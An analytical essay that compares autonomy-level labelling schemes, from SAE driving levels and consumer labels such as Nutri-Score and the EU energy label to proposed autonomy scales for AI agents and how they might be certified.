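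Koopman concludes that the survey's results are essentially meaningless, in which case they can't show that drivers misunderstand the levels. His stronger evidence is that the survey's designers misused the terms, though they included specialists in vehicle technology at MIT and in consumer education. He asks what hope the average consumer has if these specialists couldn't get the terms right.

*Levels of What* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) describes more direct evidence from a 2018 survey by Seppelt and colleagues. People could tell driver assistance from full automation but had trouble with the levels in between. This is a serious failure, because the driver's duties change at those levels.

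Novakazi and colleagues studied how drivers describe different kinds of automation. In June 2019 they put 20 drivers, one at a time, in a modified Volvo for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. The car appeared to offer a Level 2 mode and a Level 4 mode for congested roads, but a researcher was driving it from hidden controls in the back seat. The researchers told the drivers beforehand what they were responsible for in each mode and interviewed them after the trip.

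About half of the drivers' statements were about what they had to do, how much attention they had to pay or who was in control. The rest were about the car, including its abilities and limitations, or about the traffic and type of road. Twenty people in one region can't represent drivers in general, and the study didn't test whether they understood the numbers. But it suggests that a label for drivers should begin with what they have to do, whereas SAE's questions begin with whether the system controls the steering or the speed.

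When Britain approved Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system for some motorways in 2023, Ford, ministers and Thatcham all stressed that it was Level 2 driver assistance. Parts of the media still called it self-driving, according to *Levelling Up*, a guide from the IMI, a professional body for the motor industry. One product launch can't show what readers understood, but the mistake still reached them even though the level was stated publicly.

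### Koopman's modes and the insurers' words

In the same article, Koopman calls the levels "hopeless for general public education". He regularly meets technologists, journalists and regulators who misunderstand them, and his own summaries weren't accessible enough for the public. This is one expert's experience, but it fits what Britain's Law Commissions found among professionals. Nick Reed, a British transport consultant, told Parliament's Transport Committee that the levels work for engineering but not very well for communication.

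Koopman proposes a set of "modes" based on the user's role, which separate responsibility for driving, for driving safety and for other safety matters. With a Level 2 system, for example, the car may steer and brake while the driver remains responsible for safety. The phrase "the car is driving" blurs that distinction. PAVE's *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* presents the modes as an addition to SAE's levels for use in public discussion, and leaves the levels to engineers. PAVE was one of the three groups behind the J.D. Power survey that Koopman criticised.

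Insurers have favoured three words: assisted, automated and autonomous. "Assisted" makes it fairly clear that a person is still driving. The other two are less helpful, because drivers can't tell from ordinary English which one demands more of them. British law will soon reserve both words for the same group of authorised vehicles. In the Department for Transport's 2023 research, people described the new legal terminology as a "minefield", so replacing numbers with similar-sounding words may not help much.

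SAE's defence, as Wendling put it, is that the standard isn't really for the general public. This is a fair answer to critics who call the levels useless, but it doesn't support the claim that they make good labels for users. Public bodies still use them that way. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, for instance, introduces the six levels on a safety web page that also tells drivers to supervise their cars constantly.

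SAE has tried to explain the levels to drivers with a consumer chart. According to the chart, people are driving whenever they use features at Levels 0 to 2, even if their feet are off the pedals. At Level 3 they must drive when the feature requests it, and at Levels 4 and 5 they won't be required to take over. The chart reduces six levels to three instructions. A driver who remembers these has little use for the numbers, since someone who remembers only "Level 3" still has to look up what to do. Koopman says the chart oversimplifies Level 3.

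### A scale built from the driver's seat

The trouble with SAE's levels might come from putting everything on one scale, or from building that scale around the machine. We could test this by building a single scale around the user's duties instead. For the person in the driver's seat while a feature is working normally, we could ask whether they have to handle the steering or the speed, whether they have to watch the road, and whether they have to be ready to take over.

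| Label | Steering or speed | Watch the road | Be ready to take over | SAE levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 and 1 |
| Supervise | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Stand by | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Ride | No | No | No | 4 and 5 |

This is also a cumulative scale. Anyone who has to steer has to watch the road, and anyone who has to watch the road has to be ready to act. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible patterns of answers, but only these four make practical sense, so one label is enough to give all three answers. The label is also an instruction, unlike "Level 2". Koopman's three responsibilities would form a similar four-step scale if cars took them over in a fixed order.

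The failures described above are therefore evidence mainly against scales that make drivers work out their duties from a description of the machine, not against single scales in general. Koopman's own requirement that people be able to grasp a public scheme from one picture also supports simplicity. Still, none of these studies tested the four labels in the table, and drivers might confuse "supervise" with "stand by" just as they confuse the middle SAE levels.

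A shorter scale wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. Novakazi and colleagues mention a proposal by Seppelt and colleagues to use only two words, "driving" and "riding". These work well for Level 2 and Level 4, but neither word fits Level 3. People who are told they are riding may fall asleep when they still need to be ready to take over, while being told they are driving keeps them from using a feature that lets them look away.

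A duty label also has to change during a trip. The Level 4 mode in the San Francisco study worked only in slow, dense traffic. When the congestion cleared, the car gave the driver one minute to take over. A showroom sticker that read "ride" would have been wrong for much of the journey, so the label belongs on the dashboard, though the IIHS volunteers had trouble reading the existing symbols there.

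Buyers also need to know how often each label will apply. A commuter would pay far more for a car that offers "ride" on every motorway than for one that offers it only in car parks, so a buyer's label still has to include the operational design domain.

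## Whether people understand one grade better than several

Researchers have hardly tested autonomy profiles on users, so we don't know whether a buyer learns more from four ratings of an agent than from one number. But they have studied the same question for food and household appliances, sometimes with thousands of participants.

These studies measure three outcomes. Understanding is whether people can tell what a label's designers meant, choice is whether the label changes what people do, and accuracy is whether the grade matches what it is supposed to describe. Shoppers might understand a grade but ignore it, or follow a grade that ranks foods wrongly. For an AI agent, researchers could test understanding by asking users when the agent will stop for approval, choice by recording which accounts users connect to it, and accuracy by checking whether the agent actually stops.

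### How Nutri-Score turns nutrients into a letter

Nutri-Score, a front-of-pack food label that France adopted in 2017, grades each food from A, in green, to E, in dark orange. Its developers adapted a scoring system from Britain's Food Standards Agency, according to *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020).

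In the 2017 version, 100 grams of a food gets up to 10 points each for energy, sugar, saturated fat and salt. It then loses up to 5 points each for fibre, protein, and fruit, vegetables and nuts. For most solid foods, a total of −1 or less earns an A, 0 to 2 a B, 3 to 10 a C, 11 to 18 a D, and anything higher an E.

Suppose a sugary cereal has 12 unfavourable points and 5 favourable ones for fibre, for a total of 7. A salty soup with 7 unfavourable points and no favourable ones also totals 7. Both get a C, so someone trying to eat less salt can't tell from the letter which to avoid.

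### The twelve-country experiment

Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, compared Nutri-Score with four other labels. They recruited 12,015 people online, about 1,000 in each of twelve countries. Each person ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, using pictures of packets without labels. They then assigned each person one of the five labels at random and asked them to rank the same products again. A ranking was correct only if all three products were in the right order, so a random guess would be correct one time in six.

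| Label | What it shows | Increase in correct rankings (pizzas, cakes, cereals) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One letter, colour-coded | 47%, 229%, 95% | 3.07 |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | A colour for each nutrient | 30%, 143%, 50% | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | One star rating, not colour-coded | 19%, 87%, 46% | 1.37 |
| Warning symbol | A warning for each excessive nutrient | 13%, 92%, 40% | 1.28 |
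| Reference Intakes | Amounts and percentages for each nutrient | 12%, 17%, 27% | 1 (baseline) |

The odds of a bigger improvement were about three times as high with Nutri-Score as with Reference Intakes. Nutri-Score came first in every country, including Britain, where shoppers had known the traffic lights for more than a decade. In Mexico, however, Nutri-Score and the traffic lights were almost level, with odds ratios of 2.67 and 2.61 relative to Reference Intakes.

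The single letter did better than the traffic lights' separate ratings, but the Health Star Rating, which is also a single grade, did worse. Colour seems to matter at least as much as the number of ratings. Of the two colour-coded labels, the single letter had odds 1.7 times as high as the traffic lights (3.07 ÷ 1.77). Of the two without colour coding, the stars had odds 1.4 times as high as Reference Intakes. The ratios between labels with and without colour are larger, at 2.2 for the single grades (3.07 ÷ 1.37) and 1.8 for the separate ratings. These comparisons are rough, because the labels also differ in other ways.

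Some labels were also easier to miss. Only 48 per cent of the people who were shown the warning symbol remembered it, compared with 69 per cent for Nutri-Score. When Egnell and colleagues counted only the people who remembered their label, the warning symbol moved up to second place, though Nutri-Score stayed well ahead.

The task suited a single grade. People with three Nutri-Score letters only had to put them in alphabetical order, while people with traffic lights had to weigh a red for sugar against a green for fat. If the researchers had asked which pizza contained the least salt, the traffic lights would probably have worked better. Two of the five researchers, Serge Hercberg and Chantal Julia, had also developed Nutri-Score, which is a reason to look closely at the choice of task, though it doesn't undermine the random assignment.

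Other studies have measured different kinds of understanding. *A 20-Country Comparative Assessment of the Effectiveness of Nutri-Score vs. NutrInform Battery* (He, Mazzù and Baccelloni, 2023) compared Nutri-Score with a label that rates nutrients separately by asking people how well they felt they understood each label and how much they liked it. *Comparative Effectiveness in terms of Understanding of Nutri-Score and NutrInform in Spain* (Fialon, Babio and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether 1,026 Spanish adults could use the same two labels correctly. People can feel well informed and still be wrong, so a label that does well on felt understanding could do badly on correct use.

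The twelve-country result applies best to users with one question. A driver who wants to know whether to watch the road is like someone ranking pizzas by overall quality. An employer worried about leaked files is more like a shopper avoiding salt, and needs a separate rating for reach. A higher autonomy level is neither good nor bad, so it is harder to borrow the green and red of food labels, which imply one or the other.

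### What shoppers bought

Dubois and colleagues tested four nutrition labels in French supermarkets in late 2016. Nutri-Score and SENS each gave a single grade. Nutri-Couleurs used traffic-light colours for separate nutrients, and Nutri-Repère showed them as bars. Over ten weeks, the researchers put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products. They tested each design in ten supermarkets and left another 20 without added labels.

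In an analysis of almost 1.7 million purchases, Nutri-Score worked best of the labels tested, but the labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Shoppers bought 14 per cent more of the foods in the top third of their category for nutrition. They didn't buy less of the other foods, so the nutritional quality of the labelled food they bought improved by only 2.5 per cent.

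The wider evidence doesn't show that single grades generally change choices more than separate ratings do. Dubois and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Crosetto and colleagues (2020) in which people chose from a catalogue of 290 products, knowing they would have to buy some of what they picked. Of the five labels tested, Nutri-Score improved choices most and SENS least, with the two labels that rated nutrients separately in between. A review by Ikonen and colleagues (2020), which combined many earlier studies, found very small correlations with healthier choices, 0.079 for labels that interpret nutrients separately and 0.023 for single grades.

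Good quiz results are therefore weak evidence of what people will do. Shoppers' choices also depend on their habits, budgets and tastes. People setting up an AI agent may have fewer habits to overcome, so a label could affect them more, but only a study of what they allow the agent to do could show whether it does.

### Critics who say the letter misranks foods

The dairy company Lactalis has challenged Nutri-Score in court, arguing that the label treats dairy products unfairly and oversimplifies nutrition (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026, *Nutri-Score in the dock*). In June 2026, Lactalis confirmed that France's Council of State had referred the case to the EU's top court (Harvey, 2026, *Lactalis’ challenge to Nutri-Score to go before top EU court*).

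People can agree about what is in a cheese and still disagree about its Nutri-Score letter. Cheese contains a lot of saturated fat and salt, which count against it, but also protein and calcium. Nutri-Score gives no points for calcium, and it rates 100 grams of cheese although many people eat much less at a time. Cheesemakers have an interest in a better grade, but whether to count calcium and how much cheese to rate are still real choices.

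The experiments can't settle this dispute. Egnell and colleagues tested whether people could reproduce an expected ranking, not whether that ranking was right. Dubois and colleagues measured the quality of purchases with the FSA score, the same system Nutri-Score's developers used to derive the letter. If that system rates cheese as less healthy than it is, a shopper could understand the label, follow it, and appear to make healthier choices in the trial, but still have been misled.

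*Performance of the Front-of-Pack Nutrition Label Nutri-Score* (Dréano-Trécant, Egnell and colleagues, 2020) examined accuracy more directly, testing how well the label separates foods of different quality in eight European countries. Several of these researchers belong to the group that developed Nutri-Score, so an independent assessment would be more persuasive. Any assessment also needs an outside standard of nutritional quality, which critics can dispute too.

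Separate ratings for salt and fibre on a packet avoid part of the problem, because nobody has to decide how much of one makes up for the other. Someone still has to decide how much salt gets a red light. SAE's driving levels avoid weighing one factor against another by ranking systems only by how much of the driving they do. A score that averaged an agent's approval, reach and task length would have the same problem as Nutri-Score.

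### How A+ became the worst grade for a refrigerator

The European Union's energy label shows how a single scale can become misleading when nearly every product reaches the top. Starting in 1995, the label graded household appliances from A to G. As appliances became more efficient, the EU added A+, A++ and A+++, and by 2011 it had removed E, F and G from the labels of refrigerators and some other appliances.

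The EU also raised its minimum standards, and from 2014 manufacturers could no longer sell refrigerators rated below A+ (Faure, Guetlein and Schleich, 2021, *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*). The label still showed classes A to D, so a buyer could easily think that A+ was close to the best grade when it was the worst one on sale.

Heinzle and Wüstenhagen tested the extra classes on German consumers choosing televisions before the new label came into use. Half saw the original A to G scale and half saw the version with plus signs. The version with plus signs had less effect on their choices. The groups were small (90 and 97 people), and the new scale was unfamiliar.

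Faure and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2018, when Germans knew both scales. They asked 1,099 people to imagine that their refrigerator had broken down and to choose between pairs of replacements. One group saw the classes A+, A++ and A+++. A second group saw the equivalent classes on a new A to G scale (G, E and B), and a third saw both.

People were willing to pay about €331 more for the best class than for the worst with the old label, and €564 more with the new one. The average price difference between such refrigerators was €350 (694 − 344), so the best class was worth the extra money to the average participant only with the new label. The researchers estimated that the new label would raise the best class's market share from 37 to 53 per cent. The purchases were imaginary, which matters less for comparing labels than for predicting what people would actually pay.

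The refrigerators were in the same order on both scales, so in Stevens's terms the ordinal information had not changed. But A+++ and A+ are two steps apart, while B and G are five steps apart and have very different colours. People treated the steps as distances, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. Renumbering autonomy levels could therefore change how people use them, even if the definitions stay the same.

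People who saw both labels valued the best class no more than people who saw only the old label. If SAE replaced its numbers, using both systems for a long time could similarly delay the benefit.

In 2017 the EU decided to return to an A to G scale. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, had argued that the plus signs took away a clear "buy A" message (BEUC (2017)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) is also meant to keep products from crowding into the top classes again. A new label should normally start with class A empty. If officials expect further technical progress, they must consider rescaling the label when 30 per cent of units sold are in class A, or 50 per cent are in A and B.

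The first new labels reached shops in March 2021. Most models were not meant to reach class A for at least ten years, but the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) found that 90 per cent of registered washing machine models did so within six. It found the opposite problem with electronic displays, with a quarter of models in class G.

Autonomy levels don't need rescaling as technology improves, because a level such as Level 3 describes a division of work between a person and a machine, which stays the same. But a level can still come to cover too much. Companies added the plus sign in "Level 2+" to distinguish products within that level, much as A+ distinguished products within class A.

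Beneath the letter grade and energy figures, the energy label also has small pictures that give other information, such as a washing machine's noise and water use. The European Commission reports a survey of 20,073 recent buyers in ten countries, in which 62 per cent said they had used the main energy information and 37 per cent said they had also used the pictures. More than 90 per cent found the label easy to understand, and at least 77 per cent thought it had the right amount of information. These answers are self-reported, so they don't show whether people read the label correctly. Still, they suggest that designers could put an autonomy level in large type with a few separate ratings underneath without overwhelming most people.

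Officials can check an energy grade in a laboratory, usually for €1,000 to €10,000 per model. In one EU-funded project, 43 per cent of the 265 products tested had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. Inspectors had targeted products they suspected, so the figure doesn't represent the whole market. But it shows that companies' declarations can be inaccurate even when a test exists. SAE considers it impossible to specify a complete test for a driving level.

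### Haq's case for a crude number

A measure can't inform people who never notice it. This was the main argument of Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist behind the United Nations' *Human Development Reports*. In 1989 Haq asked the economist Amartya Sen to help design a measure of human welfare that could compete with gross national product (GNP), a country's total income.

In an IMF article (2004), Sen recalled that Haq wanted one number instead of a set of numbers. Sen told him this would be "very vulgar", and Haq replied that he wanted a measure "just as vulgar as GNP except it is better". The result was the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income.

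Sen objected to reducing something as complex as human development to a single number. If an index is a simple average, a country that scores 0.9 for life expectancy, 0.7 for education and 0.5 for income gets 0.7 overall. A country that scores 0.7 on all three gets the same result, though the two may need very different policies.

The press coverage changed Sen's mind about the index. Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) reports that Sen wrote that newspapers rarely noticed UN reports, but virtually every newspaper in the world covered this one. Outlook India's *For Statisticians Only* reports that in 1999 Sen still called the index "crude", but admitted that he had seen little merit in it at first.

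This is evidence about attention, which comes before understanding or choice. It is only one case, and nobody published the same report without the index for comparison. Newspapers may have liked the ranking of countries more than the number itself. The reports also printed the separate figures, so readers who wanted more detail could find it.

Haq's argument depends on what a new measure has to compete with. GNP was already a famous single number. The SAE level is the equivalent for cars, so Haq's reasoning would favour replacing it with a better single number rather than a profile. No scale for AI agents is nearly as well known, so a profile has a better chance there.

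### How fewer grades can give buyers more information

A simple grade might leave buyers better informed than a detailed score, even if they could all read the score perfectly. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that this can happen when sellers choose whether to apply for a grade, because mediocre sellers may refuse an exact score but accept a grade they share with better sellers.

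Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay £1 for each point of quality they expect. Each seller knows its own quality, and getting a grade costs £40.

If the grade is an exact score, only sellers with a quality of at least 80 apply for one. The other sellers have an average quality of 40, so buyers pay £40 for an ungraded product. A seller with a quality of 70 could charge £70 with a grade but would keep only £30 after paying for the grade, so it sells ungraded for £40 instead.

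Now suppose the only grade is "pass", for a quality above 50. Products that pass have an average quality of 75, and the others average 25. The seller with a quality of 70 can now earn £75 and keep £35, which is better than £25 without a grade, so every seller above 50 applies.

| | Exact score | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers who apply | 80 and above | Above 50 |
| Buyers' estimate for an ungraded product | 40 | 25 |
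| Typical error in buyers' estimates (root mean square) | 21 points | 14 points |

Buyers know less about the best products under pass or fail, but much more about everything else. If a grade costs less than about £31 in this example, though, enough sellers apply for an exact score to make exact scores more informative than pass or fail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen also find that a mixed scheme can be more informative than either. At a cost of £40, giving a "pass" to products from 40 to 80 and an exact score to those above 80 reduces the typical error to about 10 points.

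When the law requires every seller to have a grade, the grade doesn't need to be vague to attract them. Among 174 voluntary environmental labels in wealthy countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only five that gave exact grades or more than a few levels. They also found five mandatory labels, all of which did. This fits the theory, though five is a small sample.

Nutri-Score is voluntary, so the makers of poorly graded foods can leave it off. France may soon make it compulsory. *Le Nutri-Score pourrait devenir obligatoire dès l'année prochaine* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports that a proposal to do so failed by three votes in 2025 and returned through the budget in 2026. An EU-wide requirement now looks unlikely, according to *Beyond Nutri-Score* (Bambridge-Sutton, 2026).

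The theory also requires buyers to think less of products that have no grade. The French supermarket trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, because Nutri-Score didn't affect purchases of unlabelled foods. The trial may have been too short, at ten weeks, for shoppers to start wondering why some packets had no letter. But if buyers never think less of ungraded products, a mediocre producer has little reason to apply for a grade, however coarse it is.

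For autonomy, the theory supports using few steps on a voluntary scale, but it doesn't compare one dimension with several. Profiles could raise a similar problem, because a developer might be willing to publish "level 4" but not a profile that revealed its agent's access to a user's whole mailbox. A law that required the profile would remove that choice. The theory also assumes that every seller wants the highest grade, but a carmaker may prefer Level 2 because Level 3 brings more legal duties.

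## Single-number scales for AI agents

A developer who wants to publish an autonomy level for an AI agent must first choose a scale. Academics, a think tank, a security association and several software engineers have proposed scales since early 2025. The most fully worked out, by Feng and colleagues, rates an agent by the role it leaves to the user.

### One request at five levels

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues vary only the autonomy of their example agent. It can operate a computer's windows and menus, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

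At level 1 the user is an operator and does the planning. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts analysing data. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion, and the user makes judgements such as which sources to trust.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might handle the hypotheses and data analysis while the agent reads the reports. The user can take over the agent's share at any moment, for instance if the agent starts inventing references.

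At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user for advice, such as on which parts of the literature to examine more closely. The user can comment on the draft, pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to edit the draft or take over directly.

At level 4 the user is an approver. Before the work starts, the user can list the actions that need permission. The agent shows its plan without inviting comments and chooses its own datasets. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. Before writing up its findings, it asks the user to confirm that a short bulleted report will do, whereas a level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

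At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent turns the request into a finished report with its own code and charts. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but has no other control.

Agents at different levels respond differently to an article behind a paywall. A level 2 agent reports the problem, and the user decides whether to get the article or skip it. A level 4 agent asks for a password and leaves the article out if it doesn't get one. A level 5 agent has nobody to ask, so it finds another way to do the work.

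Each role also requires particular controls. A level 2 agent needs a way to hand work back and forth with the user, a level 4 agent needs a way to request approval, and a level 5 agent needs an emergency off switch. This is a practical strength of the scale, because an auditor can check whether a control exists without judging how clever the agent is.

The right level depends on the work, so a higher level doesn't mean a better agent. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for work where mistakes are costly and the user is an expert, and level 4 for work with many small decisions. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, though it could make sense in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. They also worry that approvers will stop reading what they approve, but an agent whose user clicks "yes" to everything is still level 4, because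 the level describes the agent's design.

### Certificates that cap an agent's level

Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could certify these levels by issuing an "autonomy certificate", a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the AI evaluation group METR, or a company.

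The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, it would carry a certificate that other developers and agents could read. If it failed, the developer would have to revise the agent or the argument.

A certificate would show one number, valid only for the combination of model, instructions, tools and environment described in its paperwork. Adding a tool that can alter a database would mean renewing the certificate, although minor changes might get a quicker review. This is close to how SAE pairs a level with an operational design domain.

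With the certificates, testers could concentrate on long-term planning in agents certified for levels 4 and 5, and on how agents at levels 2 and 3 decide when to ask for feedback. People who combine agents from different developers could also predict which ones would work together. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it.

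AI companies could also refine their safety policies, some of which treat an agent as riskier once it can complete a task such as earning its own money without help. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval. This is a good argument against a pass-or-fail test of unaided work, but it is also an argument against treating the move from level 4 to level 5 as a large increase in risk.

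"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is level 5 if its success rate reaches a threshold the tester chooses. If it falls short, a stand-by user gives approvals, as at level 4, then advice, as at level 3, and so on until the agent reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, for example, an agent that completed 60 per cent of the tasks alone and 85 per cent with approvals would be level 4.

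This test fits badly with the idea that autonomy is separate from skill. If a better language model enabled that agent to complete 85 per cent of the tasks alone, the agent would rise to level 5, even though nobody had redesigned the user's role. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent would lower the original agent to level 3 or below without any change to the agent.

The test is also weak evidence for a cap. An agent that fails without help may have stopped to wait for permission, as the certifier hopes, or it may have been unable to do the work. The success rate is the same either way, so the certifier would have to read the logs to tell which happened. Even an agent that asked for permission in every test could fail to ask on a different task. A certifier would learn more by checking whether separate software blocks the action until the user approves it.

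### Scales for security teams, courts and programmers

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, makes that kind of enforcement central. Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and modelled six levels on SAE's:

- **Level 0:** the system gives information and people take all the actions.
- **Level 1:** a person approves each action.
- **Level 2:** a person approves a whole plan, and the agent carries it out.
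- **Level 3:** the agent decides for itself within set boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything beyond them to a person.
- **Level 4:** people watch for anomalies and step in when something looks wrong.
- **Level 5:** the agent sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for businesses today.

The levels would determine who in a company must approve an agent. A business owner might approve a Level 1 system with an annual check, while a Level 4 system would need senior executives to accept the risk and might need a weekly review. This is a sensible use of an ordered scale, because each step up calls for more scrutiny. But Reavis says autonomy alone doesn't determine risk, and suggests combining the level with the kind of action an agent can take.

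*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface, uses autonomy levels for a different purpose, deciding who pays when an agent causes harm. Its five levels are based on how general the agent's work is, whether the user or the system controls when and how it acts, and what outside tools and environments it can reach. Soder and colleagues expect users to carry more liability at levels 1 to 3, where users are more clearly in charge, and less at levels 4 and 5. In their summary, however, responsibility starts to move towards developers at level 3, which leaves the scale's most important boundary, the point where liability shifts away from users, unsettled.

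Soder and colleagues present British vehicle law as a precedent for allocating liability by level. The British test doesn't use levels, so the precedent supports moving responsibility when control moves, but it doesn't show that this should be done by level. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that Britain authorises self-driving vehicles before people can use them, while no comparable system exists for agents. Users therefore have to take more care in choosing an agent. If the law excused everyone who used a level 5 agent, people could deploy one carelessly and leave the developer to pay.

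Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, rate agents by reading their code, without running them. They studied applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for creating agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher in autonomy:

- what actions the agent can take;
- how far its environment is closed off;
- whether its interactions follow a fixed sequence or have a limit;
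- how often it consults a person;
- how well people can see what it is doing.

Some ratings come almost directly from a setting in the code, such as the AutoGen setting that lets a developer choose whether an agent asks for human input always, only at the end or never. Three researchers rated ten applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.65 on consulting a person but only 0.30 on the agent's actions, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework. Cihon and colleagues don't add the ratings up, so their method produces a short profile instead of a single number.

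The programmer Steve Yegge rates the person using the agents on an eight-stage scale. dsebastien gives Yegge's wording in *AI Coding Maturity Levels*. A developer at stage 1 uses almost no AI. At stage 2, an agent in the developer's code editor asks permission to run tools, and at stage 3 the developer turns off these permission requests. At stage 5, the developer runs a single agent from a command line without permission checks. At the highest stages, the developer runs many agents at once.

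Addy Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that this ladder mixes how far a developer lets one agent go alone with how well the developer can coordinate many agents. Osmani calls the first "agency" (close to what Feng and colleagues call autonomy) and the second "orchestration". One developer might supervise ten cautious agents that keep asking for permission, while another leaves a single agent to work towards a goal all night. The first developer is further along in orchestration and the second in agency, so a single ladder can't rank them without favouring one skill.

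Yet Osmani then combines both axes into one scale of six levels. Levels 0 to 3 run from suggestions to a single agent that works until it reaches a measurable goal. At Level 4, several agents work in parallel, and at Level 5 a manager agent assigns the work and calls a person only for exceptions. The scale is easy to remember and may describe how many engineers progress. But it has no good place for a developer who runs ten cautious agents and is therefore at Level 4 in orchestration but Level 1 in agency.

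### One coding agent on every scale

Imagine an agent that repairs software for a company. A developer gives it a bug report through a command-line window. The agent makes its own plan, edits files and runs tests inside a container, a walled-off part of the computer. It can take only a limited number of steps, and it keeps a log. It contacts the developer only if it gets stuck or when it has finished the repair and needs permission to merge it into the company's main code.

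| Scale | What it rates | Range | This agent | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 1 to 5 | 4 | The user only approves and unblocks |
| Reavis | Human control over decisions | 0 to 5 | 3 | It acts freely within boundaries |
| Soder and colleagues | Generality, control and access | 1 to 5 | 3 or 4 | Broad work, but with an approval step |
| Cihon and colleagues | Five attributes in the code | No total | Higher for actions, middle for the rest | It can run any code, but within limits |
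| Yegge | The developer's way of working | 1 to 8 | 5 | One agent in a command line, few permission checks |
| Osmani | Agency, then orchestration | 0 to 5 | 2 | One bounded task with the developer nearby |

The same agent can plausibly be a 2, 3, 4 or 5 on different scales, though these placements involve some judgement. Part of the disagreement is only numbering. Reavis's scale starts at 0 and Feng and colleagues' scale starts at 1, so Reavis's 3 and their 4 are both the fourth step.

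Other differences are more serious. If the developer ran the same agent inside a code editor, it would fall to stage 3 or 4 on Yegge's ladder, although its powers and approval step would be unchanged. On Soder and colleagues' scale, the choice between 3 and 4 could affect who pays for a faulty repair. Replacing the numbers with ordinary words wouldn't help much either, because a person approves every action at Reavis's Level 1, while "approver" is the user's role at Feng and colleagues' level 4.

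The scales can put two systems in opposite orders, so a conversion table couldn't solve the problem. Suppose a team of ten coding agents regularly consults the developer about its plans, while a single agent works towards a goal and asks for help only when it is stuck. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the team is level 3 and the single agent is level 4. On Osmani's scale, the team is Level 4 and the single agent is Level 3. Anyone who hears "level 4" without the name of the scale can't tell which system has more supervision. The rival NHTSA and SAE scales for driving didn't have this problem, because they put systems in the same order.

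### Agents without one well-defined task

SAE's driving levels had advantages that other scales may lack. They divided one task between person and machine, the human had a known role, and the questions used to define the levels had nested answers. SAE was also an established standards body, and a regulator adopted its work.

SAE could list the parts of driving before asking who did each one. A general-purpose agent's tasks are harder to list in advance, because the same agent might write an email and then move money. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) similarly criticizes the EU's AI Act for presupposing products with a defined purpose and a limited range of foreseeable misuses, and argues that agents have neither. Regulators could respond by restricting agents to narrow settings, which would also make a single level more informative.

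Another response is to rate each task separately. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) has security teams choose a level for each workflow and record who answers for it and when the permission expires. A team might let an agent dismiss false alarms on its own but require approval before it disconnects a server. SAE similarly assigns levels to a car's features instead of the whole car. But a car has only a few such features, while a company's agent may have dozens of workflows. Reavis lists whether to vary the level by context as an open question and worries that doing so could make the framework unwieldy.

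Coding is the most promising place to start because programmers have shared names for the steps, such as editing, testing and merging, and can often undo a mistake. Even so, the term "coding agent" doesn't imply a particular level. Feng and colleagues put GitHub's and Replit's coding agents at level 3 and Devin at level 4, based on the products available in June 2025.

### Users who change roles or aren't human

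SAE can describe what the person in the driver's seat has to do while a feature is on. An agent's user is harder to identify because, under Feng and colleagues' definition, the user can be another agent. A level 4 agent might then get its approvals from software instead of a person. According to Osmani, OpenAI's coding tool Codex can already pass some approval decisions to a separate reviewer agent. A buyer who reads "user as approver" will probably expect a person, so a public label would have to count only human involvement.

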